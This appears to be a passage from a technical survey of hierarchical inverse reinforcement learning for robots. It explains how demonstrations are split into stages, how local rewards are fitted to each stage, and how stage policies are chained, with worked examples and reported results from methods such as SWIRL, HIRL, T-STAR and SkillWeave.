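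GORDON also depends heavily on the bonus for finishing a stage. On the task of putting shoes into a box, a robot trained with the distance reward alone opened the box in 86.4 per cent of tests. But it placed the first shoe in only 2.5 per cent and never placed the second, so it never completed the task. With the learned bonus added, it completed the task in 81.5 per cent of tests. A bonus from the simulator's own success test, with no distance reward, also gave a success rate of 0 per cent, so on this task the robot needed both the distance reward and a bonus. Protopapa and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the other long tasks.

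They plot the learned reward for three of the four long tasks, and the cuts fall close to the stage endings that the simulator recorded. But they don't report an average error, or test other cuts with the same kind of learned reward to see how much the exact position matters.

GORDON needs no stage labels, but it does need the position of every object. In these tests the simulator supplied each object's type and three-dimensional bounding box and identified the robot's parts. Protopapa and colleagues added random errors to the bounding boxes in recorded runs of the shoe task, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in position and 5 per cent in size, and the reward still separated successful from failed runs. They did not train a policy with the noisy boxes. A real robot's camera would also be unable to see some objects at times, for instance when a shoe is inside a box.

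## Fitting a simple reward to each segment

Once the demonstrations are split into segments, we know roughly where each stage ends, so a local reward only has to score how far the robot is from that end point. BNIRL uses a constant reward at a single state, and GORDON uses distance in a learned embedding. HIRL and SWIRL use measured features directly, such as position or load. Their rewards range from a plain distance to a reward inferred using a model of the robot's dynamics.

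### Squared distance to the next sub-goal

The simplest local reward for stage $i$ is

$$R_i(s) = -\lVert s - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of the transition region $\rho_i$. It needs only the recorded states and has no weights to fit. Krishnan and colleagues used it as a baseline for HIRL and called it the endpoint model.

The formula weights every feature equally, so the result depends on the units. Suppose a gripper is 2 cm from its target and the load on its wrist is 3 newtons too low. The penalty is 4 + 9 = 13, most of it from the load. With the distance in millimetres, the penalty becomes 400 + 9 = 409, and an agent trained on that reward would almost ignore the load.

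### Weighting the distance by spread

During a stage, demonstrators usually keep some features nearly constant and let others vary. SWIRL uses this when the demonstrations contain states but no actions. It replaces the plain distance with

$$R_i(s) = -(s-\mu_i)^\top\, \Sigma_i^{-1}\, (s-\mu_i)$$

where $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of the states in the segment, a matrix of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

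If two unrelated features have variances of 0.04 and 4, their weights are 1/0.04 = 25 and 1/4 = 0.25, so a deviation of one unit is penalized by 25 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. This is equivalent to dividing each deviation by its feature's standard deviation, here 0.2 or 2, and squaring the result. One unit is five standard deviations in the first feature and half of one in the second, and squaring these gives the same penalties. Changing from centimetres to millimetres doesn't affect the penalty, because the deviation and the standard deviation both grow tenfold.

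SWIRL used this reward to teach a surgical robot to cut along a line marked on gauze. The state was the tool's two coordinates and its distance from the line in camera pixels. In the first stage, the reward was higher when all three features were closer to their values at the starting point. In the cutting stage, it put more weight on the pixel distance. This fits the formula, since the coordinates change throughout the cut while the distance from the line stays small.

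The formula also counts progress towards the sub-goal as spread. In demonstration A on the rail, the gripper passes through 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 cm before the first boundary, which gives a variance of 18 and a weight of about 0.06. If its sideways wobble had a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, the sideways weight would be 100, which is 1,800 times the weight along the rail. The reward would then drop steeply as the gripper moved sideways but rise only gently as it approached the sub-goal. That helps when the path matters, as in cutting. But if the demonstrators went straight only because it was convenient, the reward heavily penalises a robot that has to make a detour.

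SWIRL's printed formula needs a correction before anyone uses it. It defines the weights as

$$C = \left( \sum_t s_t s_t^\top \right)^{-1}$$

and calls the sum a covariance. But each term is a product of raw states, and the average of such products is $\Sigma + \bar{s}\bar{s}^\top$, where $\bar{s}$ is the mean state. The two agree only if the states are measured from their mean. Suppose the first feature in the example averages 10 and the second averages 0. The raw averages are 100.04 and 4, and the weights become 0.01 and 0.25. The feature that the demonstrators controlled most tightly now counts 25 times less than the other one. Using a sum instead of an average also shrinks the reward for stages with more recorded states, which matters once one policy has to serve all the stages.

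A feature that never changes during a stage, such as a gripper that stays shut, has zero variance, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual fixes are to drop the feature or add a small constant to every variance.

*DualLQR* (2024), a controller for grasping apples that swing on the branch, simplifies the matrix further by setting all the terms between different features to zero, so each feature has its own independent weight, as in the example above. This loses information when features are correlated. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) instead fits a full Gaussian to the features in each segment, partly to detect such correlations.

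### Why spread is not the same as preference

Weighting by spread ignores what else the demonstrator could have done, so it is not true IRL. The two methods agree in the special case where the demonstrator can move to any state at any moment without effort. MaxEnt IRL with a quadratic reward then predicts states with probability proportional to $\exp\{-(s-\mu)^\top C (s-\mu)\}$. This is a Gaussian with covariance $\frac{1}{2}C^{-1}$, so $C = \frac{1}{2}\Sigma^{-1}$. The factor of one half doesn't change which policy is best within the stage. Real demonstrators have limited control, though, and moving takes effort.

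Mühlbauer, Piacentino and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations*, run the calculation in the other direction. Their system applies guiding forces to help a surgeon steer a remote robot along a path. The user records a few points on the path, each with a required precision, and the program finds a smooth motion that balances precision against the size of the acceleration commands. It then works out how much spread to expect at every point. Suppose there is one feature and one command, which moves the feature by $b$ times its size. If $c$ is the weight on precision and $r$ the cost of effort, their formula reduces to

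$$\text{spread} = \frac{b^2}{b^2 c + r}, \qquad \frac{1}{\text{spread}} = c + \frac{r}{b^2}$$

The inverse of the spread equals the true weight $c$ only if the reward doesn't penalize effort. Otherwise, a feature can look important just because it is hard to move. Suppose the demonstrator doesn't care about the feature, so $c = 0$, but $r = 25$ and $b = 1$. The spread is 0.04 and the inferred weight is 25, the same as for the tightly controlled feature in the earlier example. If the command had half the effect, the inferred weight would rise to 100.

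Human movement adds a further complication because motor noise grows with the strength of the motor command. Recordings of a fast stage may therefore vary widely even when the person is aiming carefully. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) include this noise in their model of the person when they infer the cost function.

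Fitted weights can even be small where inverse spread would make them large. In *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (2020), a robot learned a reaching task from ten demonstrations, which it observed as moving points in video. The points varied very little along one axis, and the learned costs gave that axis relatively small weights. Either weighting could be right, because the spread can be small whether the demonstrator held the feature steady on purpose or the task never involved it.

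In SWIRL's tests, the spread-based reward was competitive with MaxEnt IRL, but its performance dropped more when the dynamics changed after the demonstrations. It is a reasonable choice when no actions were recorded, as long as nobody interprets the weights as the demonstrator's preferences.

### A quadratic reward from MaxEnt IRL

If the demonstrations include actions, SWIRL can infer the weights properly. With states measured from the sub-goal $\mu_i$, the quadratic reward is

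$$R_i(s) = -\sum_{j}\sum_{l} C_{jl}\, s_j s_l$$

This is linear in the weights $C_{jl}$ once the products $s_j s_l$ serve as the features, so the MaxEnt gradient from the first section still applies:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C_{jl}} = \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[\sum_t s_j s_l\right] - \overline{\left(\sum_t s_j s_l\right)}_{\text{expert}}$$

The two terms are in the opposite order because these weights are costs, so a feature's weight increases when the expert stays closer to the sub-goal in that feature than the model predicts. Like the spread-based method, this one uses the expert's squared deviations, but it compares them with the deviations that the dynamics would produce. In principle, this comparison can distinguish features that the expert controlled from features that were determined by the physics.

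The comparison requires a model of the dynamics, which SWIRL estimates separately for each segment. When states and actions are discrete, it counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. If an action led to one state three times and to another once, the estimated probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent.

This table has no entries for actions that the expert never tried. In the first segment of the corridor demonstration, the agent goes left at cell 3 and again at cell 2. A model with only those two moves contains only one route, so every reward explains the demonstration equally well. More demonstrations and noisier movement help fill in the missing entries. Giving every transition a small starting count would also help, but SWIRL's experiments didn't do this.

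A table is impractical for continuous states, so SWIRL fits a linear rule to each segment instead:

$$A_i = \arg\min_A \sum_t \lVert A s_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

As printed, this rule has no term for the action. The controller in the earlier example halves the distance to its target at every step, so if we measure position from the target, the fit gives $A = 0.5$. That number combines the robot's physics with the expert's choices. If the gripper moves by the commanded amount $u_t$, the physics is $s_{t+1} = s_t + u_t$, and the expert chose $u_t = -0.5\,s_t$. A model without $u_t$ cannot predict the effect of any other command, so changing the reward would not change its predictions, and the gradient would be zero.

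*Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation* (Monfort, Liu and Ziebart) uses the complete form, $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $B$ describes the effect of the action and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the predicted actions are Gaussian, and the program can calculate them with one set of matrix updates per time step instead of searching a grid of states.

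Monfort and colleagues fitted separate cost functions to nine kinds of hand movement, such as reaching, pouring and opening a jar, using depth-camera recordings of people doing household tasks. The state holds the hand's position, velocity and acceleration, plus a constant 1. The constant adds linear terms to the quadratic cost, so the fit can find the quadratic's centre instead of needing it beforehand. One matrix of weights covers velocity and acceleration throughout the movement, and another applies only to the final position. They wanted to predict what a person would do next, so their results don't show how well a robot would learn from these costs.

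The table compares the three local rewards. The last column assumes eight features, as in SWIRL's gauze task, and a known sub-goal.

| Local reward | What it needs | Weights per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | States | None |
| Distance weighted by spread | States | 36, or 8 without correlations |
| Quadratic MaxEnt IRL | States, actions and a dynamics model | 36 |

Several methods relax the requirements in the last row. Levine and Koltun, in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximate the reward around each demonstration, so the expert only has to do better than nearby alternatives, not every possible path. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, generate comparison trajectories by solving control problems instead of sampling at random, so they need fewer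 of them. For linear systems, *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) treats both $A$ and $B$ as unknown. It looks for a quadratic cost that reproduces the expert's motion, though this cost may differ from the expert's own.

### HIRL's single reward

HIRL doesn't fit a separate reward to each segment. It fits one reward to the whole task and adds the robot's progress as extra features:

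$$R(s,a,v) = \theta_f^\top f(s,a) + \theta_s^\top v$$

Here $v$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which sub-goals the robot has reached. Krishnan and colleagues write that fixing $v$ gives the local reward for each stage. But for any two stages, with progress $v$ and $v'$,

$$R(s,a,v) - R(s,a,v') = \theta_s^\top (v - v')$$

The right-hand side contains neither the state nor the action, so all the local rewards differ only by constants. If one state scores higher than another in the first stage, it therefore does so in every stage.

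Such a reward can still favor completing the stages in order, because it can give points for progress. In the corridor, the agent could get one point for every step that ends with the bit at 1 and one point for every arrival at cell 5. The six-move demonstration then earns 5 + 1 = 6 points. Moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 earns 5, going straight to cell 5 and staying near it earns 3, and no other six-move route earns 6.

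What the additive form cannot do is guide the agent in different directions in different stages. The local rewards suggested earlier for the corridor were $-(s-1)^2$ before the first errand and $-(s-5)^2$ after it. In a single formula they become

$$R(s,v) = -(s-1)^2 + 8vs - 24v$$

HIRL's form allows the last term, which depends only on progress, but not $8vs$, which multiplies progress by position, so the slope stays the same after the first errand. The designer can add products of progress and features, or fit each stage separately as SWIRL does. If the products include every feature paired with every stage, the two options allow the same set of rewards.

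On six of the eight simulated tasks used to test HIRL, the additive reward produced a larger area under the learning curve than the endpoint model did. On the acrobot, the areas were 65.5 and 20.9. The endpoint model did better on Pinball (9.3 against 8.3) and on a task with two rooms (19.0 against 17.1). The published table lists the same area for HIRL, 514.113, on two different tasks, and a second figure is also repeated for that pair, so at least one of those results is probably a copying error. None of the baselines fitted a separate MaxEnt reward to each stage, so we can't tell from these tests how much the additive form reduced performance.

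Fitting each segment separately also requires a weaker assumption about the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) assumes that the expert acts optimally only within each part of the demonstration and only in the states visited there. However, the data then provide even less information about other states.

Some evidence that weights change during a movement comes from people reaching for a wall. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a high error when it fitted one set of cost weights to the whole movement, and the weights varied when it divided the movement into six or eight sections. But a model with more weights can fit the same data more easily, and a missing feature could also make the weights appear to change. A reach also has only one goal, so a change in weights does not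 by itself mark a sub-goal. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to test whether one cost function with time-varying weights can explain reaching across people and starting postures.

### What a few weights can and cannot express

A quadratic reward can work with few demonstrations because it has few weights. The reward for the gauze task needs only 36 numbers per stage, whereas a policy has to specify an action in every state. The task's 15 demonstrations contained about 725 actions, with roughly ten observations per action. Successive observations are nearly identical, so they provide less information than the same number of independent observations would. For movements with few examples, Monfort and colleagues add a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. In the video-based reaching task, cost functions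 learned from one demonstration worked about as well as those learned from ten.

The same simplicity prevents a quadratic reward from marking an obstacle as a place to avoid. The reward midway between two states is always at least the average of the rewards at those states. If a post stands midway between two equally good positions, the reward at the post must be at least as high as at either of them. The robot can still learn about the post during practice if hitting it ends the run. However, a negative squared distance is never above zero, so crashing also stops the robot from accumulating negative reward, and the designer may have to add a penalty for crashing.

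Adding sub-goals can sometimes solve the problem, because a robot can go around an obstacle by heading for a series of points beside it. In *Generalizing Robot Imitation Learning with Invariant Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, Tanwani, Lee and colleagues (2018) represent each segment by a Gaussian and follow the sequence with a quadratic tracking cost. They describe the segments relative to objects in the scene, so the targets move when the objects do. From four demonstrations, their robot learned to pick up and place an object while avoiding a movable obstacle.

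Extra sub-goals do not help with preferences that span several stages. In the gauze task, some grips pick up more material than others, which changes how the robot has to flatten the sheet afterward. A local reward for gripping contains no term for flattening, so the robot can learn to prefer one grip over another only if its training connects the two stages.

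## Joining the stages into one policy or a chain of policies

Once each stage has a local reward, the robot can learn one policy for the whole task that keeps track of its progress, or a separate policy for each stage. If it uses separate policies and the order of the stages varies, it also has to learn which policy to use next.

### One policy with a progress index

When the right action depends on what the agent has already done, the most cautious solution is to put the whole history into the state. Krishnan and colleagues start from this solution in HIRL. Their enlarged decision problem is

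$$\mathcal{M}_H = \langle S \times \mathcal{H},\, A,\, P',\, R,\, T \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ contains every sequence of states that the agent could have visited. This restores the Markov property, but the number of histories soon gets out of hand. In the five-cell corridor there are 36 possible histories after six moves and 78,732 after twenty.

The agent needs very little of this information. When the sub-goals have a fixed order, the reward changes only on entering the next transition region, so the one relevant fact about the past is how many regions the agent has reached. Let $j$ be that number. After a step to state $s'$, it becomes

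$$j' = \begin{cases} j+1 & \text{if } s' \in \rho_{j+1} \\ j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule is a Markov segmentation, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies to the state paired with the progress index, as it did in the corridor.

HIRL's list of zeros and ones has $2^k$ possible values for $k$ sub-goals, but only $k+1$ of them can occur when the sub-goals have a fixed order. With three sub-goals, these are 000, 100, 110 and 111, so a number from 0 to 3 holds the same information. With ten, there are 11 values instead of 1,024. The last value means that the task is over, so the learner needs action values for only the other $k$. One bit was therefore enough for the corridor's two sub-goals. A task with a free order, such as laying a table, can produce any combination and may need all $2^k$ values.

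*Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) gives a household version of the corridor with the instruction "Uncover the block, then cover it again." The scene with the block uncovered is both the goal of the first skill and the starting point of the second. The covered block is ambiguous too, because it appears at the start, when the robot should act, and at the end, when it should stop. A robot that looked only at the scene could keep uncovering and covering the block forever.

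SWIRL's index never goes down, so a robot that drops the gauze while pulling it tight keeps receiving the reward for pulling. The robot may still learn to pick the gauze up again, because the load on its wrist shows that it has lost its grip, but the local reward doesn't directly guide it to do so.

### SWIRL's segmented Q-learning

SWIRL applies Q-learning to the enlarged state. The procedure is short:

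1. Set the Q-function to random values for every combination of state, progress index and action.
2. Begin a rollout at a starting state, with the index at 0.
3. Choose an action using an exploration policy.
4. Observe the next state and collect the current stage's local reward.
5. If the next state lies in the current stage's transition region, raise the index by one.
6. Update the Q-function and return to step 3, until the rollout ends.

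The update moves $Q(s,j,a)$ towards

$$R_{j+1}(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q(s', j', a')$$

where $R_{j+1}$ is the local reward of the stage that follows the $j$th sub-goal. On most steps, $j'$ equals $j$ and this is ordinary Q-learning within one stage. On the step that enters a transition region, $j'$ is one higher, so the target includes the value of starting the next stage from exactly that state. The agent can therefore learn to prefer a grip that makes the gauze easier to flatten later.

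The published version needs two small corrections. The update should use "max", which returns a value, instead of "arg max", which returns an action. The pseudocode should also update the index before the Q-function, because the formula requires the new index. In the published order, the update for the step into cell 1 of the corridor would look up cell 1 with the bit still at 0. That pair never occurs, so in a table it would keep its random initial value, and nothing the agent learned about the second errand would affect what it learned about the first.

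In step 3, SWIRL gets its exploration policy from the demonstrations. It trains one policy for each segment by behavioural cloning, then collects rollouts with an ε-greedy version, which usually follows the cloned policy but sometimes takes a random action. Starting from cloned policies helps because the agent cannot practise a late stage until it has got through the earlier ones, and the success rates of the stages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four stages and random exploration gets through each one a tenth of the time. Only one rollout in 10,000 would finish. If the cloned policies succeeded 80 per cent of the time at each stage, about 41 per cent of rollouts would finish. SWIRL can fit its rewards to states alone, but cloning also requires recorded actions, so a robot that has only video of the task needs another way to start exploring.

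Training a single neural network on all the stages also lets it use what it learns in one stage in the others. For example, a car can hit the same obstacle while pulling up beside a parking space and while backing in, so crashes in one stage can help the network avoid crashes in the other. A plain table can't do this because it keeps separate entries for each progress value.

### When waiting costs less than finishing

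SWIRL's local rewards penalize distance, and adding them up over a rollout can produce an odd result. In an invented example, an agent moves along a line and must visit position 0, then position 6. The penalty at each step is the squared distance from the agent to its current sub-goal. The agent is at position 1 and can either move or wait.

Waiting costs 1 point per step. If the agent moves to 0, it completes the first stage, and its target jumps to 6. The walk there costs

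$$36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 91$$

The agent loses 92 points by finishing the task, including the step from 1 to 0. With 50 steps left, it does better by standing next to its first sub-goal until time runs out. Discounting makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 10 points by waiting forever and about 74 by finishing.

A bonus for completing the task can fix this if it is large enough. Finishing takes seven steps. With exactly seven left, the agent loses 92 points if it finishes and 7 if it doesn't, so the bonus must exceed 85. Giving the bonus only at the first sub-goal would not work, because the agent could wait until its last step to move to 0 and collect it. In practice, GORDON's robot never finished packing the shoes without a bonus. But bonuses need care, since some of StructRL's policies collected the intermediate rewards and then did nothing.

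Potential-based shaping avoids having to choose the size of a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell set out the method in 1999. The designer keeps the real reward, for example 1 point for success, and adds a term for every step:

$$F = \gamma\, \Phi(s', j') - \Phi(s, j)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, which here includes the progress index. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding $F$ does not change which policies are optimal, because of the cancellation described in the first section. The same cancellation prevents the agent from earning extra reward by looping through the same states.

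In the example, let the potential be minus the number of steps still needed. It is −7 at the start, −6 when the agent reaches position 0, and 0 at the end. With no discounting, each step in the right direction earns 1 extra point, waiting earns nothing and a step back loses 1 point. The extra points add up to 7 on every completed run, whatever route the agent takes.

The potential can also use SWIRL's squared distances, but they need an offset so that their values match where the stages meet. If $\Phi$ is $-x^2$ in the first stage and $-(x-6)^2$ in the second, the step from 1 to 0 changes it from −1 to −36, a loss of 35. The next six steps add back 36, so finishing is still best, but an agent early in training would see only a large penalty at the boundary. Subtracting 36 from the first stage's potential turns that loss into a gain of 1.

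The proof also requires the potential to be zero wherever a run ends, including when time runs out. Otherwise, an agent that stopped at position 5 would keep 6 of the 7 extra points without finishing.

### Training each stage on its own

Ending the episode at each sub-goal also stops the agent from waiting. The agent at position 1 can then stop incurring penalties by moving to 0, so it moves immediately. But this turns every stage into a separate problem, usually with its own policy.

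If an agent trained on the whole task completes each of the first three stages half the time, only one rollout in eight reaches the fourth. A policy trained separately on the fourth stage can practise it in every rollout, provided that someone can set up the starting position. Separate training also lets the stages use different features or learning methods.

The disadvantage is that no stage takes account of what follows. Suppose the first stage can end at either of two exits, with these invented costs:

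| Exit | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 7 |

A policy trained only on the first stage chooses exit A, because 3 is lower than 5. Even if the second policy acts optimally from there, the total is 13. A policy trained on both stages chooses exit B, where the total is 7.

Dietterich distinguished these two results in his 2000 work on MAXQ. A recursively optimal solution handles each sub-task as well as possible, given the solutions to any smaller sub-tasks it uses, without considering the wider task. A hierarchically optimal solution has the best total among all policies that respect the division into sub-tasks. Here the recursively optimal total is 13 and the hierarchically optimal total is 7. Even a hierarchically optimal solution may not be the best overall. For example, an agent that had to use one of the two exits could not take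 a shortcut with a total of 6 that passed through neither.

In principle, a simple fix is to end the first stage with a penalty equal to the total penalty expected in the second, which is 10 from exit A and 2 from exit B. The first policy then chooses B. Segmented Q-learning adds this penalty automatically through its update at the boundary between stages. With separate policies, someone has to estimate the penalty for every state where the first stage might end.

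### When the next policy cannot continue

In the example, the second policy can at least finish from either exit, but a learned policy may fail completely if it starts from a state it never practised. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the common picture of each policy as a funnel that takes the agent from a broad set of starting states to a narrow set of end states. A chain works when each policy's end states are among the states where the next policy can start. In skill chaining, which Konidaris and Barto introduced in 2009, the agent builds the chain backwards, with each new skill aiming for the states where the following skill can start. According to the overview, a limitation of skill chaining is that it tries to control every feature of the state, even those the next skill does not need.

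Success rates can drop sharply at the hand-over between sub-tasks. *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) cites a comparison of nine grasping policies that all completed the first sub-task about 95 per cent of the time. Their success rates on the next sub-task ranged from 0 to 78 per cent, so success at grasping barely predicted how useful the grasp would be. The paper also cites *BOSS* (2025), a benchmark that tests policies when the robot's observations at the start of a sub-task differ from those in its training. This difference alone reduced the success of four policies by 34 to 67 per cent, and thirty times as many demonstrations did not remove the drop.

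Using a single policy doesn't prevent these losses if it was trained on each skill separately. In *UniCross* (2026), one policy controls a robot hand as it grasps an object, moves it and then turns or shifts it in the hand, and only the targets change between stages. The last stage succeeded less often in these sequences than in separate tests. Moving the object had left the hand pointing downwards or diagonally downwards, whereas the separate tests started from random orientations.

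One remedy is an extra policy that moves the robot from the end of one stage to a good start for the next. It works best when only the robot is in the wrong place. If the previous stage left a table leg on the wrong side of the workbench, moving the arm is not enough. Another remedy is to let the next policy practise from the states where the previous one actually ends. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* that this becomes harder as the chain gets longer. A policy that handles more varied starting states tends to produce more varied end states, so the next policy must handle even more variation.

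### T-STAR's reward for a good ending

Lee and colleagues' method, T-STAR, trains each policy starting from the previous policy's end states and rewards it for ending in states from which the next policy can succeed.

T-STAR first trains a policy for each sub-task separately. The reward combines a hand-designed score for the sub-task with an imitation reward from GAIL, a method in which a neural network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The agent earns more when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. T-STAR then fine-tunes the policies by going through the sub-tasks repeatedly:

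1. Start the sub-task either from a normal starting state or from a state where the previous policy ended.
2. Run the policy. If it succeeds, save both the state where it started and the state where it ended.
3. Train a second discriminator to tell the successful starts from the previous policy's end states.
4. Update the policy, with a bonus for ending in a state that the next sub-task's discriminator rates as a good start.

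The full reward for sub-task $i$ is

$$R^i = \lambda_1 R^i_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 R^i_{\text{GAIL}} + \lambda_3\, \mathbb{1}[s' \in \beta_i]\, D^{i+1}(s')$$

where the $\lambda$s are weights, $\beta_i$ is the set of successful end states, and $D^{i+1}$ is the next sub-task's discriminator. The agent gets the last term only if it completes the sub-task, so it can't collect the bonus by going to a good starting position without doing the work.

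The discriminator's training target is 1 for successful starts and 0 for the previous policy's end states, with a squared penalty for errors. If $p_{\text{start}}$ and $p_{\text{end}}$ are the probability densities of the two groups and the samples are equal in size, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s) = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(s)}{p_{\text{start}}(s) + p_{\text{end}}(s)}$$

A state that is three times as common among the successful starts as among the recent ends scores 0.75. As the policy learns to end in such states, the two groups become more alike and the score moves towards 0.5 everywhere. Once it reaches 0.5, the bonus no longer favours one ending over another.

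Lee and colleagues tested T-STAR on two simulated furniture assembly tasks, a table and a chair, each with four parts to attach. They compared it with policy sequencing, which also trains later policies from the end states of earlier ones but doesn't reward a policy for ending in a state that suits the next. The results table shows the average fraction of the assembly completed, with standard deviations across five training runs.

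| Method | Table | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, task and GAIL rewards | 0.21 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.08 |
| Policy sequencing | 0.63 ± 0.28 | 0.77 ± 0.12 |
| T-STAR | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.89 ± 0.04 |

All three methods used 200 million steps of practice. The single policy usually attached at most one part, whereas both chains got much further. T-STAR completed the table in 87 per cent of attempts, compared with 59 per cent for policy sequencing, and the chair in 56 per cent, compared with 0 per cent.

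The chair figures for policy sequencing are inconsistent. A run that never attaches the fourth part completes at most 0.75 of the assembly, so an average of 0.77 implies that at least 8 per cent of runs succeeded. The improvement on the chair may therefore be smaller than 56 points, although it would still be large.

Another measurement supports Lee and colleagues' explanation. They recorded 300 end states of the chair's third sub-task at several points in training. The object positions spread out under policy sequencing, as the policy learned to handle more starts, but became more concentrated under T-STAR. The fourth policy therefore had a narrower range of starts to learn with T-STAR.

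The researchers gave T-STAR the division into sub-tasks, 200 demonstrations for each one and a signal when each was complete. The arm also returned to a fixed position after attaching each part, which removed most of the variation in its pose and left mainly variation in the furniture. The bonus measures whether a state resembles a successful start for the next stage, not how much effort that stage will take from there. So if the second policy in the earlier example could finish from both exits, T-STAR might still choose exit A.

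### Steering the hand-over without retraining

*LodeStar* (2025) argues that existing remedies for what it calls "hand-off" failures usually need a lot of practice, annotated demonstrations or heavy computation. *SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids further training by changing only how the robot chooses its actions near the end of a stage.

Their policies come from behavioural cloning, with 100 demonstrations per sub-task, and use no learned reward. People demonstrated reaching and carrying by remote control, and finger movements by guiding the robot's hand directly. Each policy is a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of actions, so it can propose several continuations of the same situation. Near the end of a stage, the robot samples a number of these sequences and predicts where each would leave it. It then scores each predicted end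 state $s$ by its average distance to the nearest starting states in the next stage's demonstrations:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{s' \in \text{nearest } K} \text{distance}(s, s')$$

The robot carries out the sequence with the lowest score, looks again and repeats. It hands over to the next stage when the score falls below a threshold, and a limit on the number of attempts stops it from searching forever. Because every candidate comes from the current stage's policy, the robot keeps to behaviour it learned for that stage.

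Tamura and colleagues ran each of three tasks 20 times on a real robot, with and without steering.

| Task | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube and turn it in the hand | 10% | 45% |
| Unscrew a nut and store it | 0% | 15% |
| Position a kettle, open its lid and put it down | 5% | 20% |

In total, successes rose from 3 in 60 to 16 in 60, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The individual results for the nut and the kettle could be due to chance, since each improved by three successes.

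Even with steering, most attempts failed, largely because the individual stages were unreliable. In separate tests of each stage, the robot reached the nut in 85 per cent of attempts, unscrewed it in 75 per cent and stored it in 30 per cent. If failures were independent and the hand-overs added none, the whole task would succeed about 19 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.75 × 0.30). The actual success rate was 15 per cent, or 79 per cent of that figure. Tamura and colleagues call this ratio composition efficiency. Across the three tasks it averaged 87 per cent with steering and 14 per cent without, so by this measure steering removed most of the loss at the hand-overs.

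The distance score includes the positions of the robot's wrist, arm and fingers but not the object's. Steering can therefore bring the fingers into a familiar pose, but it can't detect when the nut is at an awkward angle. T-STAR's tests emphasized nearly the opposite, resetting the arm but leaving the furniture where it was.

### Choosing the next stage when the order varies

A fixed chain of policies doesn't work for tasks where the right order of stages depends on the situation. Hierarchical reinforcement learning handles these tasks with options, which are small policies with their own rules for starting and stopping. A higher-level policy picks a new option whenever the current one stops.

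Venuto, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, learn a reward and a policy for every option, along with the stopping rules and the chooser. They build on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy and a discriminator against each other and then extracts a reward from the discriminator. For option $\omega$, the discriminator has the form

$$D_\omega = \frac{\exp f_\omega}{\exp f_\omega + \pi_\omega(a \mid s)}, \qquad f_\omega = r_\omega(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

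where $V$ estimates the value of a state. The last two terms of $f_\omega$ are a shaping term with $V$ as the potential. Separating them from $r_\omega$ should leave a reward that depends less on how a particular robot moves. During training, the agent receives

$$\log D_\omega - \log(1 - D_\omega) = f_\omega - \log \pi_\omega(a \mid s)$$

so it earns points for behaviour that looks like the expert's and a further amount for actions that its current policy rarely takes.

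To test this, Venuto and colleagues trained policies in one setting and used them unchanged in another. In some tests, they moved the gap that an agent had to pass through in a maze. In others, they doubled the leg length of a simulated four-legged "ant" or shortened one of its legs. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better. The scales differ between tasks.

| New setting | AIRL, no options | oIRL, 2 options | oIRL, 4 options |
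|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, long legs | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| Walking, one short leg | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 |
| Crossing lava, gap moved | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Maze, long legs | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Maze, one short leg | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Pushing a block, long legs | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Pushing a block, one short leg | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Options helped most in the maze and block tasks, which have distinct stages. For example, the ant must walk round to the left side of the block before pushing it. But two options did worse than none for walking with a short leg. Neither number of options was best on every task, and the user has to choose the number in advance.

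These tests transferred the policies, so they don't show whether a new robot could learn the task from the learned rewards. The rewards also have a different role from SWIRL's. Venuto and colleagues show in their convergence analysis that each option's reward approaches the same true reward plus a constant. If the rewards converged fully, they would all rank states the same way, and the policies and the chooser, rather than the rewards, would divide the task into stages.

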